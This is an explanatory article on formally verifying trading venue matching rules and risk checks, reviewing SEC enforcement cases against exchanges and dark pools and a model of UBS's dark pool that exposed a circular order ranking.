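# Formal verification of trading venue rules and financial risk checks, and what it shows about verifying limits on AI systems

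## Trading venues, their rules, and what a formal proof can say about them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system, or a precise description of one, has a stated property in every possible case. Makers of computer chips and aircraft software were its main early users. In the 2010s a few companies and researchers began to apply it to financial markets, where some software decides which orders trade and at what price, and other software blocks orders that would break a limit. In both cases the rules are written down beforehand, so it is sometimes possible to prove whether the software follows them. A similar question now arises for AI systems that people allow to spend money or use computing power. A cap on what an AI system may spend resembles a cap on what a trader may order, and markets have had automatic caps for years.

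A trading venue is any system on which buy and sell orders meet. The best-known American ones are registered stock exchanges such as Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, but brokers and banks also run private venues. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates them all. In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (June 2026), the SEC counted 17 working exchanges for listed stocks, up from eight in 2005. It also reported that more than half of all trading has regularly taken place off exchanges since the end of 2024.

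### One order, from broker to trade

Suppose an investor wants 300 shares of a company and will pay at most $20.01 each. An instruction with a price bound like this is called a limit order. A market order has no bound and trades at whatever prices are available at the venue.

The investor gives the order to a broker. Before sending the order to a venue, the broker's software compares its size and value (here $6,003) with the limits the broker has set, and blocks it if it would exceed any of them. US rules require this pre-trade risk check of brokers that connect to a venue.

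The order passes and reaches an exchange, where software called the matching engine ranks orders and decides which of them trade. The engine compares the new order with the order book, the list of buy and sell orders still waiting. The lowest sell price in the book is $20.02 and the investor has offered $20.01, so nothing trades and the order joins the buy side. Orders there are ranked by price-time priority, which means that the order with the better price trades first and, at equal prices, the earlier order does. Later, someone sends a market order to sell 350 shares, and the engine matches it with the waiting buy orders in that sequence.

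| Buy order arrived | Price | Shares wanted | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 (the investor) | $20.01 | 300 | 300 |
| 10:00:05 | $20.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 09:59:40 | $20.00 | 500 | 0 |

The order at $20.00 had waited longest and gets nothing, because time only breaks ties between equal prices.

Orders in stocks at $1 or more must be priced in whole cents. This minimum price step is called the tick size. Without it, a trader could jump ahead of an investor's order by bidding a hundredth of a cent more. In 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent tick for stocks whose buying and selling prices are usually very close together. The SEC estimated that the change would affect almost 1,800 stocks, as the law firm Davis Polk reported in *Reg NMS resized*. In June 2026 the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed compliance with the half-cent tick until November 2027.

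Every exchange has its own book, and US rules link the books by price. The highest displayed buying price and the lowest displayed selling price across all exchanges form the national best bid and offer, or NBBO. If no exchange displays a higher bid than the investor's $20.01, that is the national best bid, and the trade-through rule requires other venues to have procedures to prevent trades at worse prices while it stands. The rule has exceptions, and it protects only price. No rule sets time priority between venues, so a later bid of $20.01 on another exchange may well trade before the investor's.

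The SEC has proposed abolishing the trade-through rule, which is part of Regulation NMS. In October, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that proposed changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027. Anyone who models a venue's rules has to expect to revise the model.

### Dark pools

Some investors do not want to show their orders at all. A fund buying a million shares will pay more if others notice before it finishes. Dark pools are private venues that do not display their orders, and in US law they are usually alternative trading systems (ATSs). They mostly take their prices from the exchanges. *Achieving Trust without Disclosure*, by Parkes, Thorpe and Li, gives the standard case, in which the best displayed prices are $20.00 and $20.02 and the pool trades at the midpoint, $20.01.

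An order that follows a reference price in this way is a pegged order, and its price can change without any action by its owner. Once the investor's bid of $20.01 raises the national best bid, a midpoint order in a dark pool moves to $20.015, between two ticks. This is lawful because the tick size governs the prices that traders put on orders and quotations, and a midpoint trade may occur between ticks.

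Because the pool hides its orders, customers cannot watch the queue to check whether the operator ranks orders as promised. They have to rely on the operator's disclosures being true. Parkes and colleagues list six actions that authorities brought against private venues between 2011 and early 2015, over complaints such as wrong prices and leaked order information.

### What a venue must disclose

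Exchanges and ATSs meet the same legal definition. Both bring together the orders of multiple buyers and sellers and use "established, non-discretionary methods" to make those orders interact. The second requirement makes formal modelling possible. If staff picked the trades case by case, there would be no fixed rules to model. With non-discretionary methods, a venue is in principle a function, so the same orders in the same sequence, with the same market data, give the same trades.

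Exchanges and ATSs have very different disclosure duties. An exchange must win the SEC's approval before it opens and must file every proposed change to its rules. These filings are public, so anyone can look up the order types an exchange offers. An ATS need not register as an exchange if it registers as a broker-dealer and meets a lighter set of conditions. For two decades, one of those conditions was to describe its operations on Form ATS at least 20 days before opening and to amend the form 20 days before any material change. The form was a notice and did not need the SEC's approval. Under the regulation, it was also "deemed confidential when filed", according to the SEC's *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018). A customer could therefore send orders to a dark pool for years without seeing any official description of how it ranked them, unless the operator chose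 to publish one.

For venues that trade listed stocks, that 2018 release replaced the old form with the public Form ATS-N. The requirement took effect on January 7, 2019, and existing pools had until February 8 to file (Owens, Newman and colleagues, *SEC Adopts Significant Changes to Regulation ATS*, 2018). Operators must now give standardised details of order types, order-book priority and segmentation, meaning how they sort customers' orders into classes. They must also summarise the venue's structure and mechanisms, according to Sidley's *SEC Adopts New Disclosure Regime for NMS Stock ATSs* (2018). The SEC can declare a form ineffective after notice and a chance for a hearing, and a pool without an effective form loses its exemption. The SEC publishes the forms of UBS ATS, Goldman Sachs's SIGMA X2 and some thirty other pools in *Form ATS-N Filings and Information*. The reform kept the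 confidential form for private venues that trade other securities.

An outsider can therefore read the rules of every exchange and every dark pool for US listed stocks. But the filings describe the matching in English prose, which a computer cannot reason about in the way a proof requires.

### A very small proof

To prove something about a venue's rules, somebody first has to restate them as a formal model, a description in a language precise enough for a computer to reason about all the model's behaviours. The function below returns true when buy order *a* ranks ahead of buy order *b* under price-time priority.

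```
ahead(a, b):
    if a.price > b.price: return true
    if a.price < b.price: return false
    return a.time < b.time
```

A property is a precise statement that the model should satisfy in every case. One example is that whenever `ahead(a, b)` is true, the price of *a* is at least the price of *b*, so the function never places a worse price first. The proof has two cases, because the function can return true only on its first or third line. If it returns true on the first line, *a* has the higher price. It reaches the third line only when neither price is higher, so the prices are equal. The proof covers every possible pair of orders, including pairs that no tester would think to try.

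Suppose a programmer reuses the function for sell orders. Sell orders with lower prices should rank first, so the property must be reversed, and the function no longer satisfies it. A verification tool would return a counterexample, which is a set of concrete inputs that violate the property, such as a seller at $20.03 whom the function ranks ahead of a seller at $20.02.

A real order book holds many orders, so the proof must cover lists of any length. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Creating Safe and Fair Markets*, use sorting to explain how. Both are founders of the London company that sells Imandra, a verification tool for financial software, and the paper is partly a pitch, but the example is sound. A correct sorting function must put its output in order, and that output must contain exactly the items of its input. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it, a function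 that discards every order and returns an empty list would count as correct.

The proof is by induction. An empty book is in order. Suppose a book is in order and a new order arrives, which the engine inserts just before the first waiting order that it outranks. The new order then outranks nothing in front of it. If an order behind it outranked it, that order would also outrank the one directly behind the new order, so the old book would not have been in order. The longer book is therefore in order too, and by repetition so is every book that the engine can build this way. "The book is in order" is thus an invariant, a property that holds at the start and after every step. The argument relies on ranking being transitive, meaning that if *a* outranks *b* and *b* outranks *c*, then *a* outranks *c*. The three-line function meets this condition, but the ranking at a venue with dozens of order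 types may not. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects* (Passmore, 2017) treats price-time priority as only the intuition behind a real book, whose sorting is very complex.

Engineers have several ways to look for such faults:

- Testing runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can reveal an error but cannot show that none remain.
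- Model checking explores every state that a model can reach, usually after someone has bounded it (say, to four orders and five prices), and reports the steps that lead to a violation.
- Automated proving leaves the search for a proof to software, which can handle unbounded cases by induction. Imandra belongs here. On hard problems such a tool may find neither a proof nor a counterexample.
- Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean check each step of a proof that someone else supplies. They can handle much harder statements, at the price of more labour.

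### Four places where a discrepancy can lie

All these proofs are about a model. Mismatches can arise at four points between the law and an actual trade, and a proof about the model covers only part of the first.

A venue can publish a rule that is itself unlawful. For example, a rulebook might let favoured traders bid $20.0101 and so rank ahead of the investor's $20.01. The model and the code could follow that rule exactly, and the venue would still be in breach of the law. A proof helps here if somebody has stated the legal requirement as a property. "Every order price is a whole number of cents" is easy to state, and a tool would return $20.0101 as a counterexample. Other duties are harder to state this way. Private venues with a large enough share of the trading in a stock must generally not apply their access standards "in an unfair or discriminatory manner", and people have to argue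 about what that means before a computer can check it.

**Between the written rule and the model.** Suppose a dark pool's form states that pegged orders trade at the midpoint of the NBBO. Occasionally the market is crossed, which the SEC's *Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026) defines as a best buying price above the best selling price. The midpoint is then higher than a price at which someone is offering to sell. If the form doesn't specify whether the pool trades at that midpoint or waits, the modeller has to choose, and every later proof depends on that choice. Because the rule is written in English, no proof can show that the model is faithful to it. Someone has to compare the two, run the model on awkward examples and ask the venue what it meant. Crossed markets may become more common, because the June 2026 proposal would lift the restrictions on quotations that cross the market.

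The engine that handles live orders is normally a separate program from the formal model and is written for speed. Suppose the engine stores arrival times in whole milliseconds while the model treats time as exact. Two bids at $20.01 in the same millisecond then tie in the engine, which may fill the later one first, although the model rules this out. Agreement between the engine and the model is called conformance, and establishing it takes further work. Ignatovich and Passmore suggest generating tests from the model or, more ambitiously, proving that the engine and the model are equivalent. Passmore's difficult questions for venue operators include whether the engine conforms to the design and whether the documentation of order types matches the implementation.

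A proof that the code is correct doesn't cover how it is deployed and configured. The code can run with the wrong settings, or an old version can stay on one server after an upgrade. The SEC noted in 2018 that the operator of a private venue also chooses the source of the market data used to calculate the national best bid and offer (NBBO). If that feed is slow, the engine will compute the midpoint from outdated prices, even if the program has no errors. To find such faults, someone has to examine the installed versions, the settings and the trades.

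## How venues' code has departed from their published rules

Trading venues' software has departed from their published rules many times, and the best record of this is in the SEC's enforcement cases. The firms in the cases described here paid to settle, most of them without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and no court tested those findings. But the findings include worked price examples, dates of software changes and extracts from internal messages, which is enough detail to consider what someone with a formal model could have caught in each fault.

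### Direct Edge: one process in the rules, three in the software

In January 2015 two exchanges, EDGA and EDGX, agreed to pay $14 million because their rules did not match their order types. Direct Edge had run both until early 2014, and together they handled roughly a tenth of US stock trading. The SEC (2015) described the case as its first to focus mainly on exchange order types, and it had never imposed a larger penalty on an exchange.

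The problem began with orders that an exchange may not display at their own price. Suppose the national best bid is $10.00 and the national best offer, on another exchange, is $10.01. A trader sends EDGX an order to buy at $10.01 and instructs it not to forward the order to another exchange. Displaying a bid of $10.01 would lock the market, meaning that the bid would equal the offer, and US exchanges must require their members to avoid such quotations. A bid of $10.02 would cross the market, because it would be higher than the offer.

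The trader could buy on the other exchange at once, but most exchanges charge a fee to whoever trades against a waiting order and pay a rebate to the waiting order's owner. In ThinkAdvisor's *'Hide Not Slide' Orders Were Slippery and Hidden* (2015), the columnist Matt Levine gives an example in which the trader would pay $10.013 a share by taking the offer and $10.008 by waiting for a seller.

Exchanges deal with such orders by "price sliding". Direct Edge's rules contained one sliding process, which is quoted in full in the SEC's *In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc* (2015). The exchange displays the bid one tick below the offer, here at $10.00. If the offer rises, the exchange gives the bid a new time stamp and displays it at $10.01. If the bid would cross the market, the exchange ranks it at the locking price, $10.01. The passage gives no rank for a bid that would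 only lock the market, although $10.01 is the natural reading, since the trader entered that price.

In practice, the exchanges ran three processes: Single Re-Price, Price Adjust and Hide Not Slide. Hide Not Slide worked differently on EDGA and EDGX. The table shows how each process handled the $10.01 bid.

| Process | Display price | Rank price | What a seller who accepts $10.00 gets | After the offer rises to $10.02 |
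|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | $10.00 | $10.01 | $10.01 | Display moves to $10.01, new time stamp |
| Single Re-Price | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | Nothing changes |
| Price Adjust | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | Display and rank move to $10.01, new time stamp |
| Hide Not Slide, EDGA | $10.00 | $10.01 | $10.01 | Display moves to $10.01, original time stamp |
| Hide Not Slide, EDGX | $10.00 | $10.005, with discretion to trade at $10.01 | $10.005 | Display and rank move to $10.01, new time stamp, but ahead of other orders there |

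The EDGX figures adapt worked examples from the exchange's rule filing, which the SEC published in July 2014. The seller's price is based on a trade taking place at the price where the waiting order is ranked. Both versions of Hide Not Slide also had an exception for incoming orders of a type that sweeps several exchanges at once.

The half-cent difference in ranking decides who trades. Suppose an investor's Price Adjust bid of $10.01 reaches EDGX at 10:00 and a trading firm's Hide Not Slide bid of $10.01 arrives a minute later. Both appear in the public data at $10.00. Somebody then sells 100 shares at $10.00. The trading firm buys them at $10.005 because its bid ranks higher, and the investor gets nothing. If the other exchange's offer rises before anyone sells, both bids move to $10.01 and the firm's still ranks first. Under the published process, both bids would have ranked at $10.01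 from the start, with the investor's first.

The published passage also does not specify which waiting bid goes first after the offer rises, when all of them get new time stamps at the same moment. The corrected rules of 2014 keep bids under the same process in the order in which they first arrived.

Hide Not Slide began as a customer's request. In late 2008 a high-frequency trading firm, which trades by computer at very high speed, complained to Direct Edge that sliding made it lose its place in the queue. The firm said that with an alternative it would probably send 12–15 million orders a day, up from 4–5 million. Direct Edge introduced Hide Not Slide in May 2009 and explained it to all its customers by email. That month it also applied to register EDGA and EDGX as exchanges, but its proposed rules omitted the new order type.

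Direct Edge then changed the design for a new platform, on which Hide Not Slide orders would rank at the midpoint on EDGX. It consulted two high-frequency firms about the details and, at their urging, gave Hide Not Slide orders priority over ordinary midpoint orders. The SEC found that Direct Edge explained the result fully to those firms and some other members, but never to all members. The technical specifications available to every member still incorrectly listed the orders' rank on EDGX as the locking price.

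The exchanges also changed the default. Under the rules, a member who gave no instruction got the published process. In practice, the default was Hide Not Slide from July 2010 and Price Adjust from October, and EDGA went back to Hide Not Slide in November. Neither exchange filed a rule change, but staff reminded the high-frequency firms whose orders had been defaulting to Hide Not Slide to ask for it by name.

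For a short time after its launch in July 2010, EDGX broke time priority between sellers. The fault involved post-only orders, which traders usually use to earn a rebate and which an exchange generally does not match with an order already waiting. A seller was waiting on EDGX at $8.00 when a post-only Hide Not Slide order to buy at $8.00 arrived. The two could not trade, so the buy order waited too. A second seller then arrived at $8.00 and traded with the buyer immediately, ahead of the first seller. Members complained, and Direct Edge changed the software on September 2, again without a filing.

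A proof tool is good at finding this sort of fault, in which two features that each seem reasonable together break price-time priority. But the tool would have needed a model of the features EDGX actually ran. A model built from the published rules would not have included Hide Not Slide, so the fault could not have appeared in it.

Haim Bodek, who had started his own high-frequency trading firm, brought the matter to the SEC. By his account, which Levine's column takes from a 2012 newspaper article, the firm's profits fell by more than $10,000 a day in 2009, and he suspected a bug in his own code. At a Direct Edge party that December, the company's sales director told him that he was using the wrong order type. So even a professional whose income depended on the queue had not learned how it worked from the available documents.

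The mismatch between rules and software lasted from July 2010 until late 2014, when the SEC approved corrected rules. Other discrepancies surfaced during the correction. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2014), the old rulebook barred hidden orders priced better than the midpoint, but the system accepted them. The rules also referred to an opening process without describing it and omitted a minimum-trade-size instruction that members could already use.

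The remedy in the Direct Edge case was disclosure, and nobody accused the company of running an order type that was unlawful in itself. For three years, the head of each exchange had to certify that its rules described every order type. The SEC also reserved the right to make the exchanges hire a consultant to check that the rulebook gave each order type's priority "in the full range of potential order book and execution scenarios". Someone reading a prose rulebook probably could not confirm that it covered all of those scenarios.

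### UBS: orders priced in fractions of a cent

Three days after the Direct Edge settlement, the bank UBS settled a case about its dark pool, UBS ATS, whose rules Ignatovich and Passmore later modelled. UBS ATS was the largest American dark pool by value in the second quarter of 2014, with more than $416 billion in trades. UBS paid about $14.5 million, made up of a $12 million penalty, $2.24 million in surrendered gains and $0.24 million in interest.

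In its Form ATS, then a confidential document, UBS promised that its pool would accept only orders priced in whole cents and would screen for others. The SEC (2015) found that between May 2008 and March 2011 the pool accepted and ranked hundreds of millions of orders priced in fractions of a cent. This broke the tick-size rule as well as UBS's promise.

Many of the illegally priced orders came through an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which UBS offered from June 2010. Its price was the national best bid or offer plus or minus a percentage of the gap between them. The pool's user manual gave an example with a best bid of $50.00, a best offer of $50.02 and an addition of 10%, which produces a bid of $50.002. That price is illegal, and it would rank ahead of every lawful bid at $50.00. The minimum percentage was at first 1%, so when the gap was two cents, a trader could move ahead of those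 bids for $0.0002 a share, or two cents per hundred shares. UBS raised the minimum to 10% in August 2010 without amending its form, and one high-frequency firm then stopped using the order type.

An older order type, Whole Penny Offset, had a subtler fault. It let subscribers bid or offer exactly one cent away from the best bid, the best offer or the midpoint. With a best bid of $30.00 and a best offer of $30.02, the midpoint is $30.01, and adding or subtracting a cent gives a lawful price. With an offer of $30.03, the midpoint is $30.015, and the same instruction gives $30.005 or $30.025, neither of which is in whole cents. About 1.5 million shares traded this way between January 2009 and June 2010. Tests that used only even numbers of cents between bid and offer would miss the fault, but an attempt to prove that every order price is in whole cents would produce a counterexample with an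 odd number.

Tens of millions of further orders came from technical faults, most of them from a coding error in UBS's router, the program that decides where to send each order. An order may lawfully be pegged to the midpoint even when the midpoint falls on half a cent, but a limit order may not state a price such as $30.015. Instead of pegging orders, the router calculated the midpoint itself and sent ordinary limit orders stating that price. The screening UBS had described in its form would have stopped these orders, but the pool accepted them. UBS discovered the coding error in May 2010 and fixed it within a few weeks.

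UBS was much slower to fix its old platform for trading algorithms, which also produced sub-cent prices, at least partly because of bad market data. In March 2010, after the platform had sent more than a thousand such orders to other venues in a day, a compliance officer asked for a control to prevent them. A colleague proposed leaving the platform alone because UBS planned to retire it in two months. On one day in July, there were more than 17,000 of these orders. They continued until at least September, although UBS staff had known about the fault for six months and had not needed a formal proof to find it.

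The pool also had an undisclosed restriction on which orders could trade with each other. From March 2010, customers who paid to use UBS's own algorithms could avoid trading with subscribers that UBS classed as "non-natural", mostly market makers (firms that constantly offer to buy and sell) and high-frequency traders. UBS classified subscribers by subjective criteria at first, and later by a formula based on how prices moved in the second after a subscriber's trades. The manual still gave orders priority by price and then time, but the engine could pass over a market maker's order at the best price, however long it had waited, and match the customer's order with somebody else's.

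Slower investors may well welcome such protection, but the SEC objected that UBS hid it and limited it to customers who used UBS's own algorithms. When one employee suggested telling a high-frequency firm about its classification, another refused because it "raises too many questions". UBS did not send all subscribers a description of the protection until July 2012.

UBS also disclosed PrimaryPegPlus selectively. It presented the order type almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency firms, and about eight of the 35 or so existing subscribers never received notice of it. An employee cut the passage about it from the instructions he sent to one potential subscriber, partly because of an earlier business dispute. SEC examiners found the order type, and UBS withdrew it in March 2011.

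### Barclays and Credit Suisse

Much larger settlements followed in January 2016, when Barclays paid $70 million and Credit Suisse $84.3 million. According to the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016), each bank split its penalties equally between the SEC and the New York Attorney General. Credit Suisse's total also included $24.3 million in gains and interest that it gave up. Barclays admitted wrongdoing, which is rare in these cases.

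In Barclays's dark pool, LX, a tool called Liquidity Profiling placed each subscriber in a category from 0 (most aggressive) to 5 (least aggressive), and customers could block the categories they did not want to trade with. According to the SEC's account, reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016), Barclays sometimes overrode the tool by hand between December 2011 and June 2014. Most overrides moved subscribers into more aggressive categories, but some moved subscribers, including Barclays's own market-making desk, from 0 or 1 to 4 or 5. Customers who had blocked aggressive traders then traded with them without knowing it.

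Barclays also misdescribed its market data. The pool priced pegged orders using the NBBO, which it calculated from direct feeds from three exchange operators and slower consolidated feeds for the rest. It never had a direct feed from the New York Stock Exchange. When a subscriber asked, Barclays replied that it used direct feeds "for major exchanges". In April 2014, after a bestselling book had drawn public attention to the problems with slow feeds, Barclays sent out marketing material that mentioned only direct feeds.

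Other statements had little to do with how the pool matched orders. Barclays claimed to police LX continuously and to run weekly reports on harmful trading, but did neither. In October 2012 it removed its largest aggressive subscriber from a chart of the pool's top 100 participants, then used the chart in marketing until May 2014. The New York Attorney General said in a statement carried by Mondo Visione that Barclays had intentionally removed the subscriber to make the pool look safer than it was.

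Credit Suisse's pool, Crossfinder, had the same problem with prices as UBS. Between October 2009 and April 2011, three order tags let subscribers submit orders priced in fractions of a cent. The SEC counted more than 499 million executed orders with those tags, and over 117 million of them had illegal prices.

Credit Suisse had also advertised a monthly, objective and transparent score of how subscribers traded. The SEC found that the score contained significant subjective elements and that some subscribers did not get one every month. The bank had promised to expel traders whom the score marked as opportunistic from Light Pool, a second Credit Suisse venue. It did not use the score there for the first year, and afterwards such traders could continue under other system identities. Customers did not know that in some stages the bank's order router systematically preferred Crossfinder to other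 venues, or that a technology called Crosslink alerted two high-frequency firms to the existence of customers' orders. As with UBS, an SEC examination led to the investigation.

### Other cases, up to 2025

The broker ITG paid $20.3 million and admitted wrongdoing over a secret trading desk. According to WatersTechnology's *ITG's $20.3 million Settlement With SEC Sets Record For an ATS*, the desk read live feeds of order information from subscribers to ITG's dark pool, and one of its strategies traded against those subscribers. The pool's matching engine could have followed every published rule while the desk did this.

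Cases have continued since public disclosure of pools' rules began in 2019. In January 2025 the pool operator Liquidnet settled with the SEC for $5 million. Global Relay's *SEC fines ATS operator over Market Access Rule, Reg ATS violations* reports that the SEC alleged Liquidnet had failed to amend both its old confidential form and the newer public one, and had misstated its own compliance. Global Trading's *SEC Fines Dark Pool Operator Liquidnet US$5m Over Control Failures* adds that Liquidnet had paid $2 million in 2014 over its handling of confidential subscriber data.

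Two other cases settled in 2025 involved brokers. In September Bloomberg Tradebook settled charges that it had misled customers about the speed of its options data. It had advertised delivery "in fractions of seconds", according to the SEC (2025). Alston & Bird (2025) reported that in December the trading firm Virtu settled a 2023 lawsuit in which the SEC alleged weak barriers around customers' trade data and misleading statements about those barriers. Virtu's brokerage subsidiary paid $2.5 million over the barriers, and the SEC dropped its other claims, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025*.

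Regulators also acted in other cases, including those involving Deutsche Bank's SuperX+ order router (2016), the New York Stock Exchange (2014 and 2018), Citi's dark pool (2018) and BNP Paribas in Hong Kong (2015).

### What a formal model would have caught

Most of these firms had several things wrong at once, so it makes more sense to sort the faults than the firms.

Vague rule text is the easiest problem for a modeller to catch. Anyone writing Direct Edge's sliding rule as a function would have had to choose a rank for a bid that only locks the market, and a sequence for bids that get new time stamps at the same moment. But the modeller might choose the natural reading and never tell the venue about the gap.

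Undisclosed features are more common and much harder to detect. A formal model of Direct Edge's published rules could have passed every proof and still not matched how the exchange worked. Finding the difference requires running real orders through the model and comparing its trades with the exchange's. On EDGX a single order might have been enough, because a seller would have received $10.005 or $10.00 where the model gave $10.01. But only the venue and its regulator hold the full record of hidden orders, so a member could have compared only its own trades.

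PrimaryPegPlus is an exception because the formula was in the manual. Anyone with the manual and the tick-size rule could have shown that the two conflict, with little need for a computer.

Coding errors such as the one in the UBS router appear only when somebody compares the software with the model, and the comparison must cover the right program. A model of the pool alone would have shown that the pool should reject a limit price of $30.015, but half of what went wrong was in a separate program that fed the pool.

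Even comparing a model with the production system can miss faults in data and settings. Suppose the model of LX takes each subscriber's category as an input, as the matching engine did. After Barclays moves an aggressive trader from category 0 to category 5, the engine and the model both match that trader with everyone, so the comparison shows no difference. It would reveal the override only if the model also calculated the category from the subscriber's trading. Slow market data causes the same problem, because a model that receives the engine's late NBBO will produce the same prices as the engine.

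These methods cannot prevent selective disclosure or deliberate misstatement. A venue could prove its engine correct and still give the documentation only to favoured customers while showing everyone else a falsified chart.

In the table, "only against production" means that someone would have had to compare a model of the published rules with the running system.

| Fault | Main cause | Would a formal model of the published rules have exposed it? |
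|---|---|---|
| Direct Edge: missing ranks and sequence in the sliding rule | Vague or incomplete text | Yes |
| Direct Edge: three sliding processes instead of one | Undisclosed feature | Only against production |
| Direct Edge: different default from the one in the rules | Configuration | Only against production |
| EDGX: later seller traded first | Coding or design error | Only against production; a model of the real design could have shown it before launch |
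| Direct Edge and UBS: full details for some customers only | Selective disclosure | No |
| UBS: PrimaryPegPlus | Undisclosed feature | Yes, from the manual; from the form, only against production |
| UBS: Whole Penny Offset | Design error | Yes, if the rules in the model include its formula |
| UBS: midpoint sent as a limit price | Coding error | Only against production |
| UBS: sub-cent prices from the old algorithm platform | Bad data, left uncorrected | Only against production, and UBS already knew |
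| UBS: restriction on "non-natural" orders | Undisclosed feature | Only against production |
| Barclays: manual overrides of categories | Undisclosed feature | Only against production, if the model calculates the categories |
| Barclays: slower data feeds than described | Stale data and misstatement | Only against production, with an independent record of prices |
| Barclays: doctored chart and surveillance claims | Deliberate misstatement (the chart); false claims | No |
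| Credit Suisse: sub-cent prices through three order tags | Faulty order types | Only against production, unless the rules in the model include the tags |
| Credit Suisse: subjective "objective" score | Vague text and misstatement | In part, because nobody can model a score without its formula |
| Credit Suisse: router's preference for Crossfinder | Undisclosed feature | Only against production |
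| Credit Suisse: Crosslink alerts; ITG: secret desk | Undisclosed use of order data | No, because the matching could be correct throughout |
| Liquidnet: forms out of date | Incomplete text | Only against production, where the omission affects matching |
| Bloomberg Tradebook: speed of data | Misstatement | No; somebody has to measure the speed |
| Virtu: weak barriers around trade data | Configuration of access | No; somebody has to inspect the permissions |

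## Writing a venue's rules as a model and testing it for contradictions

In June 2015, less than five months after settling with the SEC, UBS issued a new Form ATS for its dark pool, this time publicly. Aesthetic Integration, the London start-up behind Imandra (and since renamed after it), turned the document into a formal model and looked for contradictions. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, put the model at about 800 lines of code. They expected that someone who knew the venue's actual specification could write one in two weeks at most. Imandra comes with generic models of order books and matching, so the user only has to write the parts specific to one venue.

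### From the filing to a model

The modeller first lists the kinds of order that the pool accepts. UBS's form lists market, limit and pegged orders, and two kinds of conditional indication, which a trader sends to show that they may want to trade, without committing to anything. When the pool finds a possible match, it sends the trader an invitation, and the trader can answer with a binding order, called a firm order. The list takes up one line of the model, and Imandra will not accept the model as complete until the modeller has defined a price for each of the five kinds.

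That price is the order's effective price, the price at which it can trade at a given moment. The table applies the form's rules to buy orders when the national best bid is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.04. Every order except the market order has a limit of $20.01.

| Buy order | Rule | Effective price |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Best offer | $20.04 |
| Limit | Limit price, but never above the best offer | $20.01 |
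| Pegged to the near side | Best bid, or the limit price if lower | $20.00 |
| Pegged to the midpoint | Midpoint, or the limit price if lower | $20.01 |
| Pegged to the far side | Best offer, or the limit price if lower | $20.01 |

Conditional indications follow the same rules as the corresponding orders, and sell orders mirror them.

Eligibility rules can bar two orders from trading with each other even when their prices are compatible. Under UBS's form, customers could refuse to trade with their own orders or with UBS, and set a minimum quantity. Under the same form, the pool makes no trades in a crossed market, and in a locked market it trades at the locking price unless a customer has opted a pegged order out.

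The last part of the model is the ranking. UBS's form ranks firm orders by price and then by time of arrival. It ranks conditional indications by price, then by size, and only then by time. If a firm order and a conditional indication have the same price and time, the firm order goes first. Imandra later published this part of the model in runnable form, and its ranking function comes down to four lines:

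```
ahead(a, b):
    if effective prices differ: return a has the better price
    if a and b are both conditional: return a.shares > b.shares
    if a.time != b.time: return a.time < b.time
    return a is firm
```

### Two properties without a result

Once the rules are written as a model, the modeller states properties and asks for a proof or a counterexample for each. The case study states four properties and reports counterexamples to two. It also formulates the other two, which came directly from the SEC's complaints, but does not report whether they hold.

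One of these rules bans orders priced in fractions of a cent. The SEC had objected that such orders jumped the queue inside the pool and gave UBS an unfair advantage over venues that rejected them. Ignatovich and Passmore's property is that no order priced this way remains in the book once the venue has processed all messages and made all possible trades, whatever state the venue starts in. A proof would cover every sequence of orders and every change the operator might make to the settings.

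Taken literally, this wording has two gaps. An illegally priced order that trades immediately is no longer in the book at the end, so it would not violate the property. And if the venue can start in any state, the book could already hold an order at $20.013, which would refute the property even if the pool never accepted such an order. A modeller could close both gaps by requiring a whole-cent limit price on every order the pool accepts and assuming that the starting book contains only such orders. The authors acknowledge that their formulation is one of several and leave the exact wording to regulators and the industry.

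The other property without a result is that only the restrictions disclosed in the form can stop a match. It is awkward to state directly that nothing else matters, so the property is written as a comparison of two states of the venue. Each state has its own best buy order and best sell order, and the two states agree on every disclosed restriction. The property requires that either both states produce a trade or neither does.

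Two states might be identical except that a pension fund's buy order meets a bank's sell order in the first and a market maker's in the second. If the pool matches the orders in the first state but not the second, something other than the disclosed restrictions has stopped the match. The pair of states is then a counterexample, and the difference between them points to the cause. UBS's hidden protection against "non-natural" traders blocked matches in this way.

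But a model written from the form would lack the hidden restriction, just as a model of Direct Edge's rules would have lacked Hide Not Slide. Checking the property on such a model can only show whether the disclosed rules have side effects missing from the list of restrictions. The check would also pass any restriction that UBS disclosed, even an unlawful one.

### Three orders that rank in a circle

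Ignatovich and Passmore had not planned to test whether the ranking was transitive. They entered the ranking function, and within two seconds Imandra rejected it because a sorting function must be transitive and this one was not. They asked for a counterexample and got three orders, all with an effective price of 10.0. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) reprints the example with the orders' sizes.

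| | Kind | Shares | Time stamp | Effective price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Firm, pegged | 8,400 | 237 | 10.0 |
| Order 2 | Conditional, pegged | 8,400 | 237 | 10.0 |
| Order 3 | Conditional, limit | 1,800 | 236 | 10.0 |

Since the prices are equal, the other rules have to decide each pair:

- Order 1 ranks ahead of order 2. They arrived at the same time, and a firm order then goes before a conditional one.
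- Order 2 ranks ahead of order 3. Both are conditional, so size counts before time, and order 2 is larger.
- Order 3 ranks ahead of order 1. One is firm and the other conditional, so time decides, and order 3 is older.

The ranking is therefore circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. However an engine arranges these three orders, at least one will be behind an order it outranks.

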